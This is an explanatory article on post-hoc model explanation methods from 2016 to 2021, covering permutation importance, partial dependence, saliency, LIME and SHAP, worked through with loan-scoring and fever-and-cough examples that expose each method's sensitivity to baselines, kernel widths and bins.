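# Post-hoc explanation methods and industry explainability toolkits, 2016 to 2021

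## What a post-hoc explanation is and where the idea stood in 2016

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour produced after training, without changing the model. It usually explains a single prediction, such as why a loan application got a low score or why an image classifier labelled a photograph a dog. The most common kind gives one number for each piece of the input. Researchers published the best-known methods, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, in 2016 and 2017, though most of the underlying ideas are older. By 2021, IBM, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all offered explanations of this kind on their cloud platforms.

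### Models a person can read, and models nobody can

Suppose a bank keeps records of its old loans. Each record lists some facts about the borrower (income, debts, years in the current job) and whether the borrower repaid. The facts are the input features. Training uses the records to produce a function, called the trained model, which takes a new applicant's features and returns a prediction. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines a predictor in this way, as a mapping from a space of features to a space of outcomes, and the definition does not require that a person be able to follow the mapping.

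Sometimes a person can. Say the bank's model is

score = 20 + 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt + 2 × years in job

with money in thousands, and the bank lends at 30 or above. An applicant who earns 40, owes 30 and has five years in the job scores 20 + 20 − 24 + 10 = 26 and gets no loan. Each extra thousand of debt costs 0.8 points, and it costs every applicant the same. That is why, as Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, point out, a single set of coefficients sums up a linear model's behaviour across all cases.

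A model like this is a glassbox model, one simple enough that its own parts serve as the explanation. The bank can show the applicant the formula. Short decision trees and short lists of if-then rules also qualify. Length matters because a linear formula with five thousand terms would help the applicant very little. Guidotti and colleagues report that researchers often use the number of non-zero weights or the depth of the tree as a rough measure of complexity.

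Tree ensembles are harder to follow than a single short decision tree because they combine many trees. In a random forest, each tree is grown on a random sample of the data, and the trees vote on the outcome. One tree with four questions is easy to follow, but a forest may have a thousand trees. Breiman, who introduced the method in *Random Forests* (2001), called a forest "impenetrable as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go". Boosted trees, which Friedman developed in *Greedy function approximation* (2001), add up the outputs of many small trees instead of counting votes. A neural network stacks layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the outputs below it and usually passes the result through a non-linear function.

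The bank could print every weight in such a network and still not understand how it reaches its decisions. The effect of another thousand of debt depends on the applicant's income, job and everything else in the record, so no single coefficient describes it. Such networks are called black-box models, a term that also covers simple formulas that vendors keep secret. People put up with opaque networks because they tend to predict better than simpler models.

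### The terms, with the loan as example

A global explanation describes the model over a whole dataset ("debt affects this bank's scores more than job tenure does"), while a local explanation covers one prediction ("this application was rejected because of debt").

A model-agnostic method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so the bank could use it on a scoring model bought from a vendor. A model-specific method works on the internals of one kind of model, so the bank would need access to the trees or weights. It would also need a different method if it later replaced its forest with a neural network. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, gave this need to change methods as a main reason for wanting a general one.

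A feature attribution is a number for each feature saying how much it contributed to a prediction. Every attribution needs a baseline, the reference input or data that stands for the absence of a feature. For the refused applicant, the baseline could be the bank's average applicant, who earns 50, owes 20, has five years in the job and scores 39. Each feature's contribution is then its weight times its difference from the average, which gives −5 for income, −8 for debt and 0 for job tenure. These add up to −13, the gap between the average applicant's score of 39 and the refused applicant's 26. If debt is instead measured against owing nothing, its contribution becomes −24, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

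Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013) start from this same calculation, βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*. It works because features in a linear model do not interact. Much of the research before 2016 was about how to handle models in which features do interact.

### Explaining a whole model

Breiman proposed permutation importance to help explain random forests, which are hard to interpret. Each tree trains on a sample of the records and leaves some out. Breiman shuffled the values of one feature among the left-out records (in the bank's case, each borrower would get somebody else's debt), ran them through the tree and collected the votes. The feature's importance is the resulting rise in the forest's error rate.

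One test used the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress to predict party from 16 votes. Shuffling one particular vote tripled the error, and a forest trained on that vote alone had an error of 4.3 percent, about the same as with all 16. The results on the diabetes data were less clear. Adding the feature with the second-highest importance to the first only cut the error from 29.7 to 29.4 percent, because the two carried some of the same information. Two identical features would both look important even if the forest could do well without either one. And since the method measures error over a dataset, it can't explain why one applicant was refused.

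Partial dependence, which Friedman introduced, shows the direction of an effect as well as its size. Set every borrower's debt to 10, leave the other features alone, and average the model's predictions. Do the same at 11, at 12 and so on, and plot the averages:

f̂(debt) = (1/N) Σᵢ f̂(debt, other features of borrower i)

Averaging can hide the effect that a partial dependence plot is meant to show. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) generated 1,000 records in which the outcome rose steeply with one feature when a second feature was positive and fell equally steeply when it was negative. They fitted boosted trees to the data. The model captured both slopes, but its partial dependence plot was nearly flat. Goldstein and colleagues instead drew one curve per record, which makes the opposing slopes visible.

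The extrapolation problem is harder to fix by drawing the plot differently. Setting everyone's debt to 500 creates borrowers who earn 15 and owe 500, and nobody like that appears in the bank's files. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, argued that partial dependence plots can be unreliable because their averages include the model's output at points far outside its training data.

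### Explaining one prediction

The obvious tool for local explanations was the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of the predicted probability at that input. A positive entry means that slightly increasing that feature would raise the probability.

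They tested it on a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations. Over 4,512 test compounds, nine of ten substructures that chemists considered toxic had positive gradients, and all five known detoxifying ones had negative gradients. Epoxide groups generally make a molecule mutagenic, but they don't have this effect in steroids. The epoxide gradients for steroids were just below zero, an exception that a global ranking of features would have hidden.

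Some classifiers output only a label and so have no gradient. Baehrens and colleagues handled these by fitting a smooth model to their labels and differentiating it, an early use of what people now call a surrogate model.

Gradients fail where the model is most certain, because the gradient is zero at the peak of the predicted probability. Baehrens and colleagues concede that their method can give no meaningful explanation where the probability is flat. In the loan case, an applicant might be so far in debt that owing another thousand would make no difference to the score. The gradient for debt would then be zero, even though debt is the whole reason for the refusal.

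Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers. Near a given image, the score for a class is roughly a linear function of the pixels, so the derivative for each pixel acts as its weight. They computed all the derivatives in one backward pass through the network, then plotted the largest absolute value across the colour channels at each pixel to make a saliency map. Combined with colour segmentation, the maps located objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge with 46.4 percent error. The winning entry had 29.9 percent error, but Simonyan and colleagues had trained only on image labels, without object locations.

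A saliency map of this kind cannot distinguish pixels that support a class from pixels that count against it, because taking the absolute value removes the sign. Its values also do not add up to the class score, since they are slopes that are accurate only near the given image.

Layer-wise relevance propagation was an attempt to get numbers that do add up. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the network's output score and pass it backwards. In their basic rule, each unit k divides its relevance R among the units i that feed it, in proportion to what each one fed in:

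Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here a is a unit's activation and w is the weight on a connection. The total relevance stays the same at every layer, so the relevances of the pixels sum to the score. The method needs access to the layers, so it can't explain a vendor's secret model or any model without layers. *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (2013) set out a separate method that applies only to random forests.

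Requiring the inputs' scores to add up to the prediction also guarantees less than it seems to. Bach and colleagues construct a rule for a linear classifier that meets this requirement but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so no input ever counts against it. They describe their method as a set of constraints that several different answers may satisfy.

The other way to examine a black box is to perturb the input, which means feeding the model changed copies and watching the output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of an image to find out which ones mattered to the classifier. Earlier methods for tabular data had similarly varied one feature at a time, and in 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko used a small example to show that this can fail badly. The the expression "1 OR 1" has the value 1. Hiding either input alone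 leaves the value unchanged, so both inputs look irrelevant and the result is left unexplained.

They hid every possible subset of the features and combined the resulting changes into a Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected value of the OR is ¾ before the inputs are known. Revealing that both are 1 raises it to 1, and each input gets half of the difference, ⅛.

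The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimated the values by random sampling. In the worst case, getting 99 percent of the contributions to within 0.01 took about 65,000 samples per feature. On most of their datasets, an explanation took under a minute on an ordinary laptop, but on heart-arrhythmia data with 279 features, explaining one prediction of one model took more than an hour. In a later paper, they improved the sampling and handled a few dozen features in seconds, which was fast enough for the bank but still too slow for photographs if every pixel is a feature.

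The sampling also treats features as independent, so it can produce unrealistic cases like the borrower who earns 15 and owes 500. Still, this was the most complete method available before 2016. It worked on any model, took interactions into account and gave contributions that add up. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also ran an experiment with 122 computer science students, who predicted a model's outputs more accurately when they saw the contributions, though each task had only three features.

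### A score of 2

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses a small model that outputs a sickness score from two features, fever and cough.

| Fever | Cough | Score |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| yes | no | 5 |
| no | yes | 5 |
| yes | yes | 2 |

A patient has both symptoms and scores 2. How much of the 2 is due to the fever, and how much to the cough?

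Removing the fever raises the score from 2 to 5, so the fever seems to contribute −3. The same is true of the cough, but the two contributions then add up to −6, while the score is 2. Adding either symptom alone to a healthy patient, who scores 0, raises the score by 5, so measured this way the contributions add up to 10. Adding the symptoms in sequence gives the right total, but each symptom's contribution then depends on the order, because the first one added gets 5 and the second gets −3.

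The choice of baseline is also open. If the baseline is a healthy patient, who scores 0, there are 2 points to attribute, but if it is the average over the four rows, which is 3, there is −1. Although the table describes the model completely, it doesn't determine any of these choices.

### From LIME to the cloud services

LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, appeared in February 2016. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme on explainable AI the same year. Integrated gradients followed in March 2017 and SHAP, which builds on Shapley values, in May. Companies later released explainability toolkits, starting with Microsoft's InterpretML in May 2019, IBM's AI Explainability 360 that August and Facebook's Captum in October. Google added feature attributions to its cloud platform in November 2019, Amazon launched SageMaker Clarify in December 2020, and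 Google launched Vertex AI with built-in explanations in May 2021.

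## LIME: fitting a simple model around one prediction

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) reasoned that a linear formula may describe a model well near a single input even if it is too simple to describe the whole model. LIME makes altered copies of that input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a short linear formula to those predictions, using the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

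### The algorithm

Suppose a classifier has labelled a newsgroup post as being about atheism, and someone wants to know why. The classifier may work on word embeddings, long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so LIME uses a second description of the post made of parts a person can recognise. For text, the parts are words, each marked 1 if present and 0 if absent, so the original post is a row of ones. For images, the parts are superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike.

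LIME then makes each altered copy by randomly choosing how many words to keep and which ones, and deleting the rest. In an image, it greys out the patches it doesn't keep. Each copy z has a matching row of ones and zeros, z′. LIME runs every copy through the model and records the output f(z), here the probability of "atheism", which is all it needs from the model.

A copy that has lost most of its words is a poor guide to the original post, so each copy gets a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original x:

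πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Ribeiro and colleagues use cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images. A small kernel width σ gives substantial weight only to lightly altered copies, while a large σ gives all copies almost equal weight.

The last step is a regression. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

L is the weighted squared error, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In the standard version, g is linear, and Ω is zero for formulas with up to K non-zero coefficients and infinite for those with more. Because finding the best K words exactly would take too long, LIME runs Lasso, a regression that penalises the size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to zero, and relaxes the penalty until K words have entered the formula. It then fits the coefficients of those K words by least squares.

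With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop. For Inception, Google's image network, it took about ten minutes.

Ribeiro and colleagues concede that the choice of parts limits what LIME can find. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, greying out patches will never reveal it. A linear formula also won't fit a model that is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

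### The sickness score by hand

The fever-and-cough model is small enough to work through on paper, since a patient with both symptoms has only four possible copies: both symptoms (score 2), fever alone (5), cough alone (5) and neither (0).

Start with equal weights. The coefficient for fever is then the average score with fever minus the average score without it:

(2 + 5)/2 − (5 + 0)/2 = 3.5 − 2.5 = 1

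Cough also gets a weight of 1, and the constant is 2. Each symptom therefore seems to add a point, but the formula gives this patient 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, while the model gives 2. The formula is off by 2 in all four cases, because no linear formula can rise when either symptom appears alone and then fall when the other is added.

If removing a symptom halves a copy's weight, the weights are 1 for the copy with both symptoms, ½ for each copy with one symptom and ¼ for the copy with neither. The weighted average score is (2 + 2.5)/1.5 = 3 with fever and 2.5/0.75 = 3⅓ without it. Fever's coefficient is the difference, −⅓, so fever now seems to lower the score.

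Nothing about the patient or the model has changed, only the kernel width. With Euclidean distance, the whole range looks like this:

| Kernel width σ | Weight after removing one symptom | Coefficient of each symptom | Formula's score for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 1 | +1 | 4 |
| 1.40 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 1.20 | 0.5 | −⅓ | 2.9 |
| 0.66 | 0.1 | −2.3 | 2.1 |
| close to 0 | close to 0 | −3 | 2 |

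The last row gives the same −3 as removing a single symptom. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) derives the same limit for LIME in general, if the regression does not penalize its coefficients.

Every row is the best linear fit for its width. A wide kernel gives a rough estimate of fever's effect on the prediction across all combinations of symptoms, while a narrow one roughly estimates how the prediction would change if this patient's fever went away. Both are reasonable things to want to know, but a user who sees only a bar chart can't tell which one it shows. Lundberg and Lee call LIME's choice of kernel heuristic and derive a different one that makes the regression return Shapley values.

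### Choosing which predictions to show

Somebody who wants to judge a whole model has time to read only a few explanations, say B of them. Submodular pick is the method Ribeiro and colleagues propose for choosing them. It starts from a table W of absolute coefficients, with a row for each prediction and a column for each word. A word's overall importance is Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ), so words that turn up in many explanations score high. The coverage of a set V of predictions is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of its explanations:

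c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ · 1[Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some i in V]

A word counts only once, however many of the chosen explanations contain it, which keeps the selection varied. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so the algorithm adds one prediction at a time, always the one that raises coverage most. Coverage is submodular, meaning that each prediction adds less when the set is already large. This guarantees that the algorithm reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues left the image version for future work, since a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

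### What the 2016 experiments found

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models whose workings were known. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to at most ten words for any one review. LIME recovered over 90 percent of the words the models used. Removing words one at a time did much worse on the trees, where removing a single word often leaves the prediction unchanged. This is good evidence that LIME finds the right words in small models, but these models were simple enough to read without LIME, and the experiment did not measure whether the size and sign of each coefficient were right.

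A newsgroup classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group.

To test the classifier on other data, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject. Its accuracy on these pages was 57.3 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. They then trained a second classifier after removing many of the words that would not generalize. Its accuracy was lower on the newsgroup test, at 88.6 percent, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0 percent, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on new data.

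Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, none of them experts in machine learning, then chose between the two classifiers. Each worker saw explanations for six posts, with six words per explanation. The workers chose well even when the explanations came from simple word removal, and they did best with LIME and submodular pick. In another test, workers marked words for deletion from the worse classifier over three rounds. Its accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers had never seen those pages. Each path through the three rounds took about eleven minutes of work.

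In the husky and wolf experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier to detect snow, to see whether people would notice. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The ten included a husky in snow labelled as a wolf and a wolf without snow labelled as a husky. Afterwards, the students saw the same ten predictions with LIME's explanations.

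| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the design makes it hard to say how much of it is due to LIME. The same students answered the same questions about the same pictures twice, and there was no comparison group that took a second look without the explanations. The flaw was also well suited to LIME, since snow fills whole patches of a photograph and is easy to recognise.

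*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes a harder task, from an experiment by Arora and colleagues, in which people edited hotel reviews to make a language model less confident in its verdict while keeping the meaning clear to a human reader. LIME explanations did not make people better at this, but the coefficients of a single linear model trained to imitate the whole classifier did.

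### Different answers from different runs

LIME generates the altered copies at random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise".

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tested this on artificial data with eight features. A decision tree split the data into six regions, and within each region three of the features decided the label. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. The top three features often differed between runs. In several regions LIME also ranked the features that the tree used to split the data above the three that mattered locally. When Zhang and colleagues drew LIME's samples ten times closer to one of these points, LIME identified the right three features.

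Using more copies resolves the disagreement between runs. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows. But if the sampling is too wide, those values describe the model over too large an area, and adding more copies won't help.

LIME's instability depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Over 50 runs, LIME selected nearly the same features each time, including race and age. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) reports a stability index for LIME on several kinds of tree model. On German credit records, the index was 0.79 for random forests and 0.64 for LightGBM, a library for boosted trees.

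### Applicants who owe 19 and 21

LIME needs one more step for tables of numbers, because "debt is absent" has no obvious meaning. By default, its library divides each feature's values into four bins with equal numbers of training records. A feature counts as present in a copy if its value falls in the same bin as the original value. An explanation then reads "debt between 20 and 30" instead of "debt".

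*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg) shows that when the model being explained is linear, LIME's coefficient for a feature is the model's own weight multiplied by the gap between the mean of the applicant's bin and the average of the other bins' means. Features that the model ignores get zero, as one would want. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) had already found a similarly desirable result for a simplified version of LIME, whose coefficients are proportional to the model's gradient.

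But suppose that debts are spread evenly from 0 to 40 thousand and that, as in the bank's formula, each thousand lowers the score by 0.8 points. The four bins have means of 5, 15, 25 and 35. An applicant who owes 21 is in the third bin, whose mean is 6.7 above the other bins' average of 18.3, so debt gets a coefficient of −5.3. For an applicant who owes 19, in the second bin, the same calculation gives +5.3. The bank's scores for these two people differ by 1.6 points, yet LIME would report debt as a large drawback for one and a large advantage for the other. With five bins, both applicants fall in the middle one, and debt gets a coefficient of zero for both.

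Zero is arguably a fair answer for somebody with average debt, but the answer depends on the number of bins, a setting few users would think to examine. Any two applicants who share all their bins also get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model scores them differently.

### No good way to set the width

Kernel width is harder to judge than the bins. The default width for tabular data grows with the square root of the number of features. Garreau and von Luxburg show that when there are many features, this default is wide enough to give every copy nearly the same weight. LIME then compares the model's average output when a feature stays in its bin with its average output overall, which is closer to a partial dependence plot than to a local explanation.

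They still recommend wide kernels, since narrow ones need far more copies and give erratic coefficients. In their test on wine data, one coefficient changed sign as the width varied. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, also used wine data and found that a width of 0.1 made every coefficient zero, while raising it from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features. The zeros arise because the library adds a small penalty on large coefficients, and this penalty dominates when the weights are tiny. Text explanations seem less sensitive to width, at least when the kernel is already wide. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) reports that widening such a kernel changed the explanations of linear models very little.

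This advice is in tension with Zhang and colleagues' finding that closer sampling was needed to pick up the features that mattered locally. Recent work has not resolved the disagreement. *Regional Explanations* (2026) trained a random forest on 80 percent of 1,000 German credit records, each with 20 features, and ran LIME on the rest. It found that a slight change in width could change the coefficients greatly. The paper notes that the true local importance of features is unknown in real applications, so users have no reference for tuning the width.

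### Inputs that no one would write

LIME's altered copies, such as a post with half its words missing or a photograph with grey patches, do not resemble real data. In *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, Akhavan Rahnama and Boström (2019) compared the altered copies of each of 717 newsgroup posts with the most similar real posts, using a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same source. With 20 or more copies, the test detected a difference for all 717 posts. With 100 copies, the classifier's outputs on the two groups also differed for 716 of the posts. The researchers got the same result for every ImageNet photograph they tested.

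A test should be able to tell mangled text from real text, and that result alone doesn't show that the explanations are wrong. The finding about outputs matters more because LIME fits its formula to those outputs. The formula's predictions also matched the classifier poorly, and worse for photographs than for text.

Tabular LIME draws each feature independently, so the borrower who earns 15 and owes 500 is back.

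### Repairs, and what they cost

In *Why model why?*, Dieber and Kirrane (2020) reviewed the literature and found that researchers mostly used LIME as a benchmark for their own methods and rarely evaluated its output. Researchers have since proposed more fixes, and in *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) catalogue more than forty variants, about twenty of which address instability.

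Some variants of LIME change where the altered copies of the input come from. DLIME clusters the training data and uses real records near the input instead, which removes the randomness. Other variants change the regression or its settings. BayLIME uses Bayesian regression to include prior knowledge, S-LIME estimates how many copies a stable explanation needs, and OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances stability against fit. Anchors, from the same team as LIME, replaces the linear formula with an if-then rule.

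These methods make the explanations more repeatable. *ITL-LIME* (2025) compared the features selected in repeated runs. In one setting, the agreement was 0.79 for plain LIME, 0.91 for a variant that samples near the decision boundary, and 0.97 for S-LIME. DLIME and the paper's own method, which both use real records, scored a perfect 1. But a method that always named the same three features would also score 1, so agreement is weak evidence that the features are right. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) notes that DLIME may miss subtle patterns in the model. It proposes a more flexible surrogate, which fits better but takes more computation.

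More realistic copies can make LIME's explanations less stable. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) filled the image patches that LIME removes with photorealistic content and explained each of 100 images ten times. On a scale where 1 means all ten runs rank the patches identically, plain LIME scored 0.889, the photorealistic version 0.852, and another variant, LIME-G, 0.723.

It is hard to choose among the variants because their inventors have rarely compared them with each other. Knab and colleagues found no public code for half of them, and many papers test a new variant only against the original LIME. The original remains popular. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) attributes this to LIME working on any model and running faster than an exact Shapley calculation.

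## Shapley values and the SHAP framework

LIME gives each symptom in the sickness example a coefficient anywhere from +1 to −3, depending on the kernel width. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee set out to remove the need to choose a kernel width. Their framework, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), divides a prediction among its features using a rule from game theory for dividing payoffs among players.

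### How the Shapley value divides a payoff

Suppose several players earn a payoff together and have to share it. A function v gives the amount that any group of them, called a coalition, would earn without the others. A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in v when the player joins. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed giving each player an average of these contributions. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes this average as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

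One way to compute it is to let the players join one at a time, note what each adds on arrival, and average over all possible orders. With n players, this gives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not include player i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Shapley values can explain a model by treating its features as players and its output as the payoff. For the patient with fever and cough, with a healthy patient as the baseline, whichever symptom is added first raises the score from 0 to 5, and the other lowers it to 2. Each symptom's share is the average of +5 and −3 over the two possible orders, which is 1, and the two shares add up to the patient's score of 2.

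The two fives cancel out. If either symptom alone gave a score of 1 instead of 5, each symptom would add a point, and the shares would still be 1 and 1. So a reader cannot tell from these shares whether the symptoms' effects add up or work against each other.

Shapley's rule is the only one with four properties, usually called axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole payoff.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
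- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if two games are combined by adding their payoffs, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

### Six methods with the same form

Štrumbelj and Kononenko used Shapley values to explain predictions in 2010. Datta, Sen and Zick independently arrived at nearly the same calculation in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), as part of a wider set of measures of how inputs affect a system's output. Their method, QII, replaces the features outside a coalition with random values drawn separately for each feature. This breaks any correlation between those features, so a drawn income may be implausible given the drawn debt. An earlier paper from the same group, *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (Datta, Datta and colleagues), also derived a measure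 of influence from axioms, using only a set of points labelled by an unknown classifier.

Lundberg and Lee extended the argument from axioms to methods that had not been based on game theory. They define an additive feature attribution method as one whose explanation has the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M

where each z′ is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent. They place six existing methods in this class. LIME fits such a formula directly. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, both for neural networks, divide the difference between the output and a reference output among the inputs. The other three already used Shapley's equations: Shapley regression values, which require retraining the model on every subset of features, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's Shapley sampling values, and QII.

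Any explanation made up of a constant plus one number per feature has this form, so sharing it is a fairly weak connection between the methods. The stronger claim is that only one method in the class satisfies three further properties.

Local accuracy requires the constant and the attributions to add up to the prediction. LIME with a very wide kernel fails this for the sickness score, since its formula gives 4 for a patient who scores 2. Missingness requires a feature absent from the input to get an attribution of zero, which all six methods ensure. Consistency requires that if a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in one model as in another, its attribution in the first model is no lower than in the second.

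### What the uniqueness theorem assumes

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have all three properties, so any other method in the class must violate local accuracy, consistency or both. Their proof relies on a 1985 result by Peyton Young, who showed that efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity uniquely determine the Shapley value. Consistency is essentially Young's monotonicity, so the proof does not need additivity as a separate axiom.

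The uniqueness theorem is not true without symmetry. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* lists symmetry as an assumption, but the 2017 paper leaves it out as redundant. A rule that always adds fever first and cough second has the theorem's three properties but is not the Shapley value. It gives fever +5 and cough −3, which add up to the patient's score. Absent symptoms get nothing, and a symptom's share never falls when its contribution to every coalition rises. Most people would accept symmetry as an assumption, so the gap is easy to repair.

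The theorem also holds only "for a given simplified input mapping", so someone must first decide what the model's output is when a feature is missing, because most models can't run with a blank where income should be. In the sickness example, using a healthy patient as the baseline gives each symptom +1. If a missing symptom is instead treated as equally likely to be present or absent, the expected score is 3 when neither symptom is known, 3.5 when one is known to be present and 2 when both are. Fever then gets +0.5 if it joins first and −1.5 if it joins second, for an average of −0.5. Fever's contribution changes from positive to negative, although both sets of values are Shapley values and satisfy every axiom.

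The theorem determines how to divide a total only after someone has assigned a value to each coalition. Lundberg and Lee use the model's expected output given the features in the coalition, and they call the resulting Shapley values SHAP values. Because that expectation is hard to estimate, their model-agnostic methods usually treat the features as independent. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) lists three common ways to value a coalition: replace the missing features with a fixed baseline, average over values from random records, or average over values that fit the known features. The choice matters most when features are correlated, as income and debt usually are.

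### Kernel SHAP

Computing Shapley values exactly requires running the model on every coalition of features. Each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions, because every existing coalition can either include it or leave it out. Ten features make 1,024 coalitions, and thirty make more than a billion. If each run took a thousandth of a second, explaining a single prediction with thirty features would take about twelve days.

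Kernel SHAP gets around this by turning the problem into a regression much like LIME's. It picks a coalition, keeps the applicant's values for the features in it, fills in the others from background data and runs the model. After doing this for many coalitions, it fits an additive formula to the outputs by weighted least squares. The weight of a coalition z′ with |z′| of the M features present is

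π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|)]

where C(M, |z′|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty coalition and the full one. In practice, this means that the fitted formula must match the model exactly on both, which is what guarantees local accuracy.

For the sickness score, the two single-symptom coalitions each have a weight of ½. The constant must be 0 and the two coefficients must add up to 2, so the regression minimises

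½(5 − φ_fever)² + ½(5 − φ_cough)²

and the answer is 1 for each. The formula then gives 1 for a patient with only a fever, while the model gives 5. It is exact for the patient being explained and for the baseline but fits badly in between, and no other formula that is exact at those two points has a smaller total error.

Kernel SHAP's weights are quite different from LIME's. With 15 features, a coalition of one feature has a weight of 1/15, a coalition of seven has 1/25,740, and a coalition of fourteen has 1/15 again. LIME gives the most weight to copies that closely resemble the original input, whereas Kernel SHAP gives just as much weight to copies that keep only one of its features. Kernel SHAP explains one prediction but does not describe the model's behaviour close to that input.

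Lundberg and Lee prove that the regression returns exact Shapley values when it includes every coalition. They acknowledge in a footnote that economists had found an equivalent formulation, which dates from 1988. Including every coalition would save no computation, so Kernel SHAP samples them. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) describes two refinements in the SHAP library's version. When the library samples a coalition, it also samples the complement, the set of features that the coalition leaves out. If the budget covers every coalition of some size, the library uses them all instead of drawing at random.

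An older approach adds features in random orders and averages each feature's contributions. Regression usually makes better use of the model runs because each run helps estimate all the attributions at once. Considering fewer coalitions also saves time. In *Coalitional Strategies for Efficient Individual Prediction Explanation*, Ferrettini, Escriva and colleagues (2021) detect groups of related features and evaluate only those groups, which is faster than SHAP but somewhat less accurate.

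Faster methods exist for particular kinds of model. Tree SHAP handles decision trees and their ensembles. Deep SHAP, for neural networks, computes Shapley values for small components, such as a single activation function, then combines them in a backward pass through the network, as DeepLIFT does. The combination step is a linear approximation, so the results are not exact Shapley values for the whole network.

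### The evidence in the 2017 paper

Lundberg and Lee first compared Kernel SHAP with Shapley sampling and LIME on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used 3 out of 100. For one input to each tree, they estimated one feature's attribution 200 times at each sample size. Kernel SHAP, helped by a penalised regression, needed fewer model runs than Shapley sampling for the same accuracy. LIME's estimates sometimes converged to quite different values. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* reports an earlier version of this experiment, in which LIME's kernel reversed the direction of some effects.

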